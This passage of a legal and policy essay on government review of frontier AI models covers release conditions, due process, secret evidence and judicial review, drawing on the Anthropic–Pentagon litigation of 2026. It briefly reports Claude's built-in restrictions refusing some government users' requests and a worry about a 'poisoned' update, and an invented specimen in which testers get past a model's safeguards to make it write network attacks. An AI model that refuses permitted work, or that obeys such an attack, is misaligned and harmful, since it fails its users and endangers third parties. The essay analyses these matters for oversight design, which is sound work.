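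That leaves the reviewer with fewer choices, but it can still do more than approve or refuse. It could ask the developer to offer the model on the developer's own servers for some weeks first, so that outsiders could look for dangerous abilities while the developer could still withdraw it. Supporters of open models may object that this delays researchers who need the weights to study the model. The reviewer could give some of those researchers early access under security rules, but that would create another list of favoured partners.

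### A specimen condition

Suppose that a fictional developer offers Model A only through its own servers. The figures in this specimen are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Finding | On 3 March, government testers used a published method to get round Model A's safeguards. In 60 of 200 attempts, the model wrote a working attack on a test network. No model already on sale did so in 200 attempts with the same method. |
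| Required action | Before general release, the developer must block this method and close variants of it. Until then, it may serve customers whose identity it has verified, and must keep records of their hacking-related requests for 90 days. |
| Measure of success | The model writes a working attack in no more than 4 of 1,000 new attempts with the method and its variants. |
| Verifier | A laboratory from the reviewer's public list, which has not worked for the developer or a competitor in the past two years, runs the test within five working days of the developer's request. The reviewer pays. |
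| Expiry date | The condition ends when the model passes the test, or on 2 May if that comes first. The reviewer may renew it for 30 days only if the current version has just failed the same test. |

The finding keeps officials from making demands unrelated to the risk. An official who wanted a new factory or a friendlier corporate policy would have to connect that demand to the 60 successful attacks. The comparison with other models also makes it harder to single out one company when a competitor's model has the same fault.

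The second part states exactly what the developer has to do, which keeps the reviewer from asking for more during the negotiation. Anthropic's commitment in June to work with the government was worded so loosely that it could cover almost anything. With an exact requirement, the developer can choose how to block the method, and officials who want more must produce another finding.

The numerical measure stops a developer from declaring the problem solved after a few good demonstrations, and it stops an official who dislikes the company from repeatedly asking for a little more improvement. The number of attempts also affects how reliable the test is. With 1,000 attempts, a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent would pass only about 3 percent of the time, while one with a rate of 0.2 percent would pass about 95 percent of the time. These figures assume that the attempts are independent,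 so the laboratory must use varied attacks instead of repeating one prompt.

With an outside verifier, neither the developer nor the official who imposed the condition decides alone whether it has been met. The reviewer pays the verifying laboratory because one that depended on the developer for fees might want to please it. Laboratories that recently worked for a competitor are excluded because they might be biased against the developer. The field is small, so these exclusions may leave few qualified laboratories, and the reviewer might then have to accept one with an older connection and publish that fact.

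An expiry date prevents a temporary repair order from becoming a permanent licence. But an expiry date alone would let the developer do nothing for 60 days and then release the dangerous version. The renewal rule prevents this because an unrepaired model will fail the test again, so the condition will be renewed. If the reviewer neglects to test the model, the condition lapses and the reviewer is accountable for the result.

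A test of 1,000 attempts cannot measure every danger. If officials believed that one of the developer's partners was too close to a foreign military, their finding would have to describe that relationship, perhaps partly in secret. They might then require the developer to close the partner's account, and an auditor could confirm the closure from the access records. The condition would expire after a year unless officials produced current evidence about the partner.

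## Telling the developer the case against its model

A developer can't fix a fault or show that the testers made a mistake unless it knows what they found. When the government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company complained that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Congress could require written notice with one sentence of legislation. Until it does, American developers have to rely on the Constitution, which judges have enforced in several national security cases.

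### What due process protects

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. A court first asks whether the government has taken something the amendment covers. If so, the court decides how much procedure the amendment required. It weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including cost. The government must usually give at least notice and a chance to answer before the loss.

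A developer owns its weights and code, and it may have binding contracts to supply customers. It is less certain whether it has a property right in a release that has not yet happened. Debevoise's *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014) makes a similar point about takeovers, which companies usually submit for review before closing, while their property interests are still contingent. The strength of a developer's claim would therefore depend partly on the wording of the review statute. The claim is stronger if officials must approve every model that meets a stated standard than if they can refuse at their discretion.

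A developer also has a weaker legal claim to an approval that officials can withdraw whenever they like. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court denied a company compensation for losing its legal hold on Iranian assets because that hold depended on a licence the president could revoke at any time.

A company that claims the government damaged its reputation without due process must also show that the government removed a legal right, such as the right to compete for public contracts, or that the stigma largely shut the company out of its business. Courts call this the "stigma-plus" test. An official statement that a model is unsafe would probably fail the test by itself, but could pass if combined with a ban on federal purchases. In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, a federal judge made a preliminary finding that the Pentagon had probably denied Anthropic due process when it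 blacklisted the company.

### The wind farms in Oregon

The leading case on notice in national security reviews concerned four wind farms. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese executives of the Chinese manufacturing group Sany, looked for sites where it could demonstrate Sany's turbines. In March 2012 it bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon, in and around airspace that the US Navy restricted for training and bombing. It moved one site after the Navy complained, but the new location was still inside the restricted area.

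Ralls notified CFIUS in June, after completing the purchase. It filed 25 pages arguing that the deal was harmless, answered questions and gave officials a presentation. On 25 July CFIUS ordered it to stop construction and stay off the sites. Eight days later CFIUS also barred it from selling the companies until it removed everything from the land, including the concrete foundations. On 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the companies within 90 days. Nobody told Ralls what the danger was or what evidence officials had. The government later conceded that other foreign-owned turbines stood near the same airspace.

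Ralls sued. The law bars courts from reviewing the president's decision to prohibit a deal, and a district judge dismissed the case. The appeals court in Washington reversed that ruling in July 2014. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Judge Henderson explained that the court could decide whether Ralls should have had a chance to answer, though not whether the wind farms threatened security.

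The government argued that Ralls had bought the companies knowing that the president might undo the deal, and had lost its protection by not seeking approval first. The court disagreed. Ralls had full ownership under Oregon law as soon as the sale closed, and the government could not weaken that ownership by announcing in advance that it might take the property away.

Henderson concluded that, before the president acted, Ralls should have received notice of the intended action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls's meetings with officials were no substitute, because it could not address concerns they had not shared with it. The government did not have to disclose classified material, and the president did not have to hear Ralls personally if CFIUS had already heard it properly.

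In November 2014 the district judge told CFIUS to hand over the unclassified material, consider a written rebuttal and send the president a new recommendation. CFIUS also had to list any documents it withheld under executive privilege and explain why, so that Ralls could object. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* reports that the judge refused to let Ralls sell the companies in the meantime, noting that Ralls planned to accept $50,000 for assets worth $6 million. Later that month CFIUS produced 3,487 pages and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. Officials could evidently have shared a great deal in 2012 without revealing classified information.

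The disclosure did not let Ralls keep the wind farms. Ralls and the government settled the lawsuit in November 2015 (Welitzkin, 2015, *Lawsuit settlement seen as unlikely to affect CFIUS*). They kept the terms secret, but fDi Intelligence relayed a Chinese broadcaster's report that Ralls could choose its own buyer and was welcome to submit future deals. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* suggests that Ralls wanted to preserve a victory that impressed Chinese customers, while the government avoided a ruling on whether CFIUS could issue orders without the president.

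More than two years passed between the president's order and the release of the documents. Any frontier model would be out of date by then, so a developer needs the right to be told the case against its model and to reply during the review.

### Listed, removed and listed again

In August 2026 the same court applied the *Ralls* rule to another kind of security decision. Hesai is a Chinese company that makes lidar, the laser sensors some self-driving cars use to measure distances. In January 2024 the Defense Department put Hesai on a list of "Chinese military companies". Listed companies cannot get contracts from that department or the Department of Homeland Security, or certain support from the Energy Department.

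Hesai sued. That October the Pentagon removed it from the list and immediately relisted it with new reasons and evidence. Hesai's lawyer recalled being "briefly elated, and then crushed" (Todd 2026, *Litigators of the Week*). The Pentagon did not give Hesai the unclassified evidence for the second listing, or a chance to answer it, before the decision became final. The statute did not expressly require either step.

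In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Judge Garcia held that the Constitution required both. The list damaged Hesai's reputation and automatically excluded it from certain contracts, which satisfied the stigma-plus test. The government objected that Hesai had not named any contract it wanted, but the court said that losing the right to be considered was enough. Four days earlier, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the drone maker DJI had lost a due process claim because it argued only that the listing broadly shut it out of its business, when it still led the market.

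The government also argued that any error was harmless, meaning that it could not have changed the result, because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have submitted or why that evidence would have mattered. The district judge accepted this argument, but the appeals court did not. Hesai could not tailor its answer to evidence it had not seen, and the new listing differed from the first in important ways. The court reasoned that an agency that leaves out a required procedure altogether cannot treat the omission as harmless if the effect is uncertain.

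The court sent the case back so that the Pentagon could give Hesai a proper chance to respond, but left the 2024 listing in place, as it had in earlier cases about terrorist organisations. The Pentagon had also listed Hesai again in June 2026. A developer could likewise win in court and still be unable to sell its model. Congress could prevent this by making a restriction lapse ten days after such a ruling unless officials had disclosed their unclassified case, considered the developer's reply and made a new decision.

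### When officials may act first

Officials can sometimes act before they hear from a company, but they need a reason specific to the case. The Pentagon argued that advance notice might help companies hide their ties to a foreign government, for instance by concealing who owned them. Garcia found no "particularized" explanation of how Hesai would do this. Hesai was publicly traded and already knew that the Pentagon was interested in it.

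The court compared Hesai's case with *Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing* (1974), in which the Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because somebody could have moved, hidden or destroyed it if they had given notice. The court in Hesai's case also cited the closure of a foreign mission, where fast-changing international relations had called for prompt action.

Officials will seldom have reason to act against an unreleased model before notifying its developer, because the public cannot use the model yet and a few days' notice does little harm. The main exception is a developer that might respond to bad news by publishing the weights. A short-term order to hold the release would deal with that danger, provided the developer received the evidence at the same time and could reply while the order was in force.

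A model already in public use presents a harder problem. If attackers are using it to shut down hospital computers, waiting five days for a reply could cost lives. A court would probably accept an immediate restriction, much as the Supreme Court in 1908 let Chicago seize food that its inspectors considered rotten before the owner had a hearing. But urgency rarely justifies keeping the evidence from the developer, which is usually the only company able to close the gap. The official using the emergency power should have to record:

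- the attack, and the evidence that it works;
- the harm likely to occur in the time a reply would take;
- why a narrower order would not prevent that harm;
- if officials are withholding evidence, why telling the developer would make the danger worse.

On the public evidence, the government would have struggled to meet the last condition in June 2026. A senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's response to the problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Officials had therefore presumably already discussed the problems with the company, so they could have put the evidence in writing without alerting anyone new. They would also have had to explain what had changed since the release, which they had reportedly approved.

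The existing appeal within the Commerce Department is a poor safeguard. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020), a company directly harmed by one of the bureau's actions can generally ask the under secretary to reconsider. But Anthropic's letter came from the secretary, so even if the procedure covered it, the under secretary would have been reviewing a superior's decision.

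After an emergency order, a developer should get the written case within 24 hours and have three days to reply. An official who did not sign the order should make a fresh decision within a week. The Constitution probably allows more delay. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a process that could take 90 days to review the suspension of a bank president facing criminal charges, but that would be too slow for a frontier model.

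### Evidence the developer may not see

*Ralls* and *Hesai* entitle a company only to unclassified evidence. If officials classify the important part, the company may receive thousands of pages and still not know why it lost. *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls* predicted that the unclassified file would not contain enough for Ralls to answer the government's main concerns.

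Suppose officials intercept a message suggesting that an employee of one of the developer's partners gave a foreign army access to a model. They cannot show the developer the message without risking their source. The table compares four ways to handle it.

| Method | Who sees the secret evidence | What the company still cannot contest |
|---|---|---|
| Unclassified summary | Government officials | Whether the summary is accurate and the source reliable |
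| Private reading by a judge | The judge | Any allegation that appears only in the secret evidence |
| Security-cleared lawyer or engineer | A person working for the company | Points that depend on colleagues whom the cleared person may not consult |
| Special advocate | An independent lawyer who represents the company's interests | Points that depend on facts the advocate cannot ask the company about |

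A summary might say that an employee of a named partner shared access in May. The developer could check the partner's logs and perhaps show that the account was already closed, but it could not show that the translation of the underlying message was wrong. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury should have considered providing a summary, or giving access to a cleared lawyer, before it used secret evidence to freeze an Islamic charity's assets. The court found the failure harmless, however, so the charity gained little.

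American agencies often show secret evidence to the judge alone. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave itself that option for any court case about its export controls, but said the rule created no right to bring one. In 2024 Congress provided the same option for cases about the Pentagon's list. A judge may notice contradictions in the evidence, but is unlikely to spot a mistake in a hacking test that an engineer would see at once. DJI's lawyer told Todd that it was "tough to be guessing at the government's rationale", although the unclassified record sometimes contained clues.

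A cleared representative can find such mistakes, but a clearance does not guarantee access. DJI asked for access because one of its lawyers had top-secret clearance, yet its team was still guessing at the classified evidence on appeal. Lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners read classified evidence under court orders that forbid them to discuss it with their clients. In a model review, a cleared engineer would often be more useful than a lawyer. Large laboratories are more likely to employ one already, so the reviewer should help a new laboratory get an engineer cleared when the laboratory first gives notice of a large training run.

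Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases, and Canada adopted them in 2008 after its Supreme Court struck down an earlier procedure for secret evidence. Both countries have since used them in other cases. The advocate can challenge the evidence and argue for more disclosure, but after reading the evidence usually needs permission to discuss the case with the client. An advocate who cannot ask about the partner's employee, for instance, will not learn that the employee was on leave in May. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under anti-terrorist control orders must know enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

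Courts can also use secret procedures when they don't need them. The UK Supreme Court held its first secret hearing in 2013, in an Iranian bank's challenge to a Treasury order that cut the bank off from British finance. The judges concluded that the secret material had made no difference. The bank won, partly because the Treasury had not given it notice or a chance to respond.

Most evidence in a model review concerns how the model behaves, which the developer can observe. Officials should therefore be able to give cleared engineers the full test records, and use a special advocate for intelligence about partners or employees. They should give the developer a summary specific enough to answer, unless it would warn a suspected spy inside the company. In that case, a judge could hear a special advocate and then approve a restriction on the model for up to 30 days. This limit would sometimes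 force the government to choose between protecting a source and keeping a model off the market, and security agencies would certainly object.

### A reply within 30 days

A routine review can include a written reply without exceeding 30 days, if officials finish most of their testing in the first 17.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1–17 | Officials test the model and tell the developer about serious faults as they find them |
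| 18 | Officials send their concerns in writing, with the evidence and the decision they propose |
| 23 | The developer's reply is due |
| 24–27 | Testers repeat the disputed tests and try any repairs |
| 28–29 | A second team checks the proposed decision |
| 30 | Officials decide |

The letter on day 18 should state the public criterion, the number of attempts and successes, the results for comparable models and the remedy officials have in mind. It should include records of the successful attempts and a summary of anything withheld.

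Suppose a model needs extra safeguards if it takes over a test network in at least three of ten attempts, and testers record four successes. The developer reads the records and replies that in two of the successes the model used a password the testers had left in a file by mistake. The testers remove the password and make 20 new attempts, of which three succeed. That 15 percent rate is half the limit, so the model does not need the extra safeguards. If eight had succeeded, officials would have had a much firmer basis for requiring them.

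Officials should not be able to rely on a ground that was not in the letter. If the new tests reveal another problem, officials should send the developer the evidence and allow at least two more days for an answer, using the review's single extension if necessary. Otherwise they could do what the Pentagon did to Hesai, and replace a reason the company had contested with one it had never had a chance to answer.

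The schedule leaves only a little over half of the 30 days for the first round of tests, and five days is a short time for a small developer to study hundreds of test records. If the developer asks for longer, the 30-day clock should stop until it replies. A developer that accepts the findings could answer on day 19 and spend the remaining time on repairs.

### Protecting what each side reveals

To answer properly, a developer may have to explain how it trained the model or how its filters work. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but a leak to a competitor is hard to trace. The reviewer should keep the material on its own secure computers, record who opens it and exclude outside testers who also work for a rival. It should use the material only for the review, unless it finds evidence of a serious crime or an immediate danger.

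A developer that suspects unequal treatment will want to see the test results of a rival's model, which may be unreleased. Officials can disclose results for models already on sale and let an independent expert check the rest. Officials should normally name a competitor that supplied the original complaint, since the developer may have good reason to question its motives. They should protect the identity of an employee who reports a danger, because the employer could retaliate.

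The evidence against a model may also be instructions for misusing it. Officials should send working attacks through a secure channel to a few named engineers, who should not publish them before the developer has repaired the model. If the same method works on other companies' models, those companies need a warning too, but it should not reveal the first developer's secrets. If the model finds a flaw in somebody else's software during testing, its maker should hear about the flaw promptly.

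An intelligence agency that helps with the review may want to keep a newly discovered weakness secret in order to exploit it. The reviewer should then leave that weakness out of its case, because it cannot fairly refuse a model over a fault that it keeps the developer from fixing. If the weakness is too dangerous to leave in a released model, the reviewer has to tell the developer, even if the agency can then no longer exploit it.

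## Giving reasons that a court can test

A developer's reply to the case against its model achieves little if officials can ignore it. American law deals with this mainly through arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which a court sets aside an agency's decision if officials did not make and explain it reasonably. The judge checks whether the officials' reasons connect the evidence with the standard in the statute, and does not decide whether the model is dangerous. This suits a technical subject because most judges can tell when officials have left an obvious objection unanswered or changed their explanation, even though few could assess a hacking test.

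### What the judge looks for

The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency explained that most carmakers would fit belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. The Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate because the agency could have required airbags instead and had not considered doing so.

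The Court described four failings that make a decision arbitrary. In a model review they might look like this:

- Officials rely on a factor Congress did not intend them to consider, such as the developer's political donations.
- They entirely overlook an important part of the problem, such as whether models already on sale give attackers the same help.
- Their explanation contradicts their own evidence, for instance by calling the safeguards weak when testers could not get past them.
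- Their explanation is too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

Officials also have to defend a decision on the reasons they gave when they made it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on shares they bought during its reorganisation. The commission had relied on older court rulings that, in the Supreme Court's view, did not support its decision. The Court refused to uphold the decision on other grounds and sent the case back. The commission then reached the same result for new reasons, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947. The *Chenery* rule stops government lawyers from inventing a justification after a developer sues, but the agency may still reach the same decision with a better explanation after the developer wins.

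An agency may change its policy, but it has to explain the change. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Federal Communications Commission had begun treating a single broadcast swear word as indecent after years of tolerating isolated ones. The Supreme Court accepted the change because the commission had acknowledged it and given good reasons. The commission did not have to prove that the new policy was better than the old one. It would have had to explain more if the new policy had contradicted its earlier findings of fact, or if people had relied heavily on the old policy. A reviewer that clears a model and restricts it a few days later would therefore have to explain what it had learned in between.

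The stated reason must also be the real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the commerce secretary said the census should ask about citizenship because the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. The record showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence could have justified the question, but sent the decision back because the reason was contrived. The administration was short of time before the census and dropped the question.

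*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, but the Court kept the deferential test for facts and policy. A judge would therefore decide independently whether answering a prompt counts as a "release", but would usually accept the testers' finding about how often a model broke into a network. Congress can still openly give officials discretion, for example by letting them require "appropriate" safeguards, and the judge then checks that they stayed within it.

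### The blacklisting of Anthropic

The most detailed application of these rules to an AI company came from a dispute over military purchasing. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary, gave the company three days to agree and threatened otherwise to designate it a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

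The next afternoon, a Friday, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He called the decision final.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the analysis afterwards, in a four-page memorandum describing the risk on Monday 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day under section 3252 of title 10, which lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

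Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and issued her final ruling on 27 August, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then the government had produced its administrative record, the material officials had before them when they decided. Lin called the record slim because Michael's memorandum contained the entire rationale.

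That rationale had also changed during the lawsuit. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company produced unrebutted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every version beforehand. Michael repeated the warning in a declaration on 17 March, but a week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" update, and said that real-time access was not the department's true concern. They also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, which left the Pentagon's loss of trust in Anthropic as the only objection specific to the company.

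The statute required Hegseth to determine in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed a sentence saying that none was, and sent congressional committees six identical letters that discussed no alternatives. Nothing in the record suggested that anyone had considered one, although Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon's regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it.

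Lin concluded that officials had written the justification to fit a decision they had already announced. Lin did not object to Hegseth's having a preference before he received the analysis, which the Supreme Court had allowed in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). But officials in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering an immigration policy, while the analysis here took one business day. Anthropic had also worked with federal agencies for years without anyone documenting a supply chain concern, and the government kept discussing cooperation over Mythos after the designation.

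| Anthropic's claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won | Officials punished the company for criticising them in public |
| Denial of due process | Won | They gave it no notice or chance to answer first, and showed no emergency |
| Unlawful ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Won | The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban |
| Misuse of section 3252 | Won | The section covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement about contract terms |
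| Failure to follow required procedure | Won | Officials ignored milder measures, and the wrong official assessed the risk |
| Arbitrary and capricious designation | Won | The reasons were implausible, contradicted the evidence and appeared pretextual |
| Unauthorised orders by federal agencies | Won against nine, lost against others | The nine had issued final orders to stop using Claude |
| President's directive exceeded his powers | Lost | Anthropic did not show that he had clearly gone beyond his constitutional authority |

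The appeals court in Washington had left Hesai's listing in force while officials repaired it. Lin refused to do the same with this designation because its faults went beyond procedure and the government had shown no harm from the five months it was suspended. She decided to set the designation aside and issue a permanent injunction. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI elsewhere.

Several of these faults would have been easy to avoid. Hegseth could have waited for the analysis before announcing the result, asked Anthropic whether it could switch Claude off remotely, and recorded why ordinary purchasing rules were not enough. A reviewer of models could do the equivalent within a 30-day review. The four-page length was not itself a fault, since a short decision is adequate if it deals with the facts that matter.

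### The opposite result in Washington

The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under that Act, so Anthropic had to sue there too. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the exclusion. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

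On 25 September, a month after Lin's order, the same D.C. Circuit judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure that it would perform when needed. Judge Henderson, who wrote the *Ralls* opinion on companies' right to see the evidence against them, dissented.

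The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. Section 3252 requires a risk from "an adversary", while the 2018 Act covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. A supplier that openly limits its product fits the 2018 wording more easily. The 2018 Act also lets the secretary delay notice when an urgent security interest requires immediate action. Katsas held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards.

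But the judges also read similar facts differently. Lin noted that when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from a public health agency, Anthropic helped fix the problem and nobody suspected malice. She also noted that the company had told the Pentagon it did not object to the use of Claude in the overseas operation. On speech, Lin found that refusing the contract term would not by itself have led to the punishment, whereas Katsas thought the refusal was the reason for it.

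Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. This is a good argument for letting a customer change suppliers, because an army need not wait for a supplier to fail it in battle before choosing another, and a judge is badly placed to say how much doubt a commander should tolerate.

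Distrust of a developer is a weaker reason to reject a model for a reviewer who controls what everyone else may buy than for a buyer choosing for itself. Trust still matters, because an approval may depend on the developer's promise to keep its filters running. But the reviewer should have to base distrust on conduct that bears on that promise, such as a false statement to testers or a broken condition of approval. Otherwise the reviewer could cite "trust" when it simply dislikes the company.

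Critics of the Washington ruling worry about how far it reaches. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain of what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats.

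On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, it complains of "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in mid-November. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold, by agreement, until the Washington court ruled. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 Act, even though it lost under section 3252.

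### How far judges defer

The drone maker DJI's challenge to its place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies is a better example of ordinary deference, because it was less politically charged. The D.C. Circuit decided the case on 14 August 2026. The Pentagon had to show that DJI was knowingly receiving help from the Chinese government through certain military-linked programmes. Its public evidence was that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that, according to a news article, such centres received subsidies and tax breaks.

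DJI replied that this showed only that it could apply for the benefits. Garcia, who wrote the opinion, accepted the Pentagon's inference that DJI was receiving them. The law requires only evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and judges give agencies considerable freedom to draw conclusions from it. DJI's lawyers denied in their brief that it had received such help, but their denial could not outweigh the evidence in the record. A developer should therefore give the reviewer its own evidence during the review, while that evidence can still enter the record.

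By that standard, a careful log of test results would nearly always support a finding about a model. A developer would have a better chance challenging what officials concluded from the log, or what they left out.

DJI also complained that the Pentagon had not listed Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said were in the same position. The court rejected this too. An agency acts arbitrarily if it departs without explanation from a position it has taken in a similar case, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did when it approved two bitcoin products and then refused a third that seemed much the same. But nothing suggested that the Pentagon had ever considered those three companies, and it did not have to investigate every comparable firm before listing one.

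Even where the APA applied, Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with competitors' models might fail as a complaint of unequal treatment if officials had never reviewed those models. The comparison would be stronger if the statute made added risk part of the standard, because officials who ignored other models would then have overlooked something Congress told them to consider.

DJI won on one point. Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to find that DJI "contributes" to China's defence industry. The Pentagon's report had a section with that heading, but officials had blacked out all the text under it. The trial judge upheld the finding anyway, using arguments from government lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia held that this broke the *Chenery* rule, because nobody could tell whether the Pentagon had relied on those facts.

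DJI's victory may not last. The trial judge can now read the secret explanation and uphold the finding on that basis, and the Pentagon had already listed DJI again in June 2026 with new reasons. *Chenery* requires officials to have a reason when they act, but not to show it to the company.

### Decisions that escape the test

Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act's functions from the APA's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review, so no court could have set aside the June directive to Anthropic under the APA as arbitrary and capricious, even if its reasons were weak. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or had no power to act at all. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited the second argument to cases where officials go entirely beyond their powers and break a specific prohibition in a statute. A developer whose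 only objection is that the evidence is poor therefore has no claim. This gap is probably the strongest reason to give model review its own statute instead of leaving it to export law.

The APA also doesn't cover the president's decisions, because it applies only to agencies and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not one. Lin could still act against the agencies that carried out the president's directive, but she rejected Anthropic's claim that the directive itself exceeded his powers. If a statute let the president make the final decision on a model, as the law on foreign takeovers does for acquisitions, written reasons would lose most of their benefit. Congress should name an official below the president and require that official to sign the decision.

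A request that a company may legally refuse is also hard to challenge. The APA test usually applies only to "final agency action", meaning a finished decision with legal consequences. An informal decision can qualify. Hegseth's post did because in it he told contractors, with immediate effect, whom they could not deal with. The request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 probably would not qualify, because it did not change the company's legal position.

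Congress could close this gap by treating any official request to delay or limit a release as a final decision that requires written reasons. Officials would reasonably object that developers and testers need to talk freely. The rule could therefore exempt technical suggestions testers make during a review, provided nobody makes the release date depend on them.

Careless drafting can also leave courts unable to review a decision. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), an employee challenged his dismissal by the director of the Central Intelligence Agency. The statute let the director dismiss any employee whenever he deemed it "necessary or advisable" for the country's interests. The Supreme Court held that this gave judges no standard for testing the decision, so the employee could pursue only his constitutional claims. A law that lets a secretary restrict any model he deems dangerous would risk the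 same result. Congress should therefore state the facts the secretary must find before restricting a model.

### Court time and product time

Anthropic got its first injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, which is exceptionally fast. The June controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so even a lawsuit filed on the first day and decided that quickly would have restored the model only about a day early. Lin's final order came 171 days after the complaint, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling came after 200. If a court sends a decision back, that adds further delay.

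A court can make an exception and hear a case after the restriction has ended if the same company can reasonably expect the same treatment again and the restriction is too short-lived for a lawsuit to finish in time. Garcia pointed to this exception in explaining why a newer list had not clearly ended DJI's case. A developer that releases several models a year could use the exception to get a ruling that would apply to future restrictions, although the ruling would not bring back the sales it had lost.

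A statute could shorten the first stage by requiring officials to complete the record before they sign a decision and to file it in court one day after a developer sues. The judge would then have ten days to decide whether to suspend the restriction. That is enough time to read a three-page decision and check whether officials answered the developer's main points, though not to master hundreds of test logs. In an emergency, officials could file a short statement first and their full reasons with the fresh decision a week later.

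The main objection to this kind of court review is that it makes agencies defensive. Officials who expect a lawsuit may write a hundred pages where three would do, or approve a dangerous model because a refusal takes longer to justify. The statute can reduce this problem by barring developers from raising objections in court that they could have raised during the review, so that officials know which points they have to answer. Officials should also have to give brief reasons for approvals, so that refusals are not the only decisions they must justify.

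### Two models with the same score

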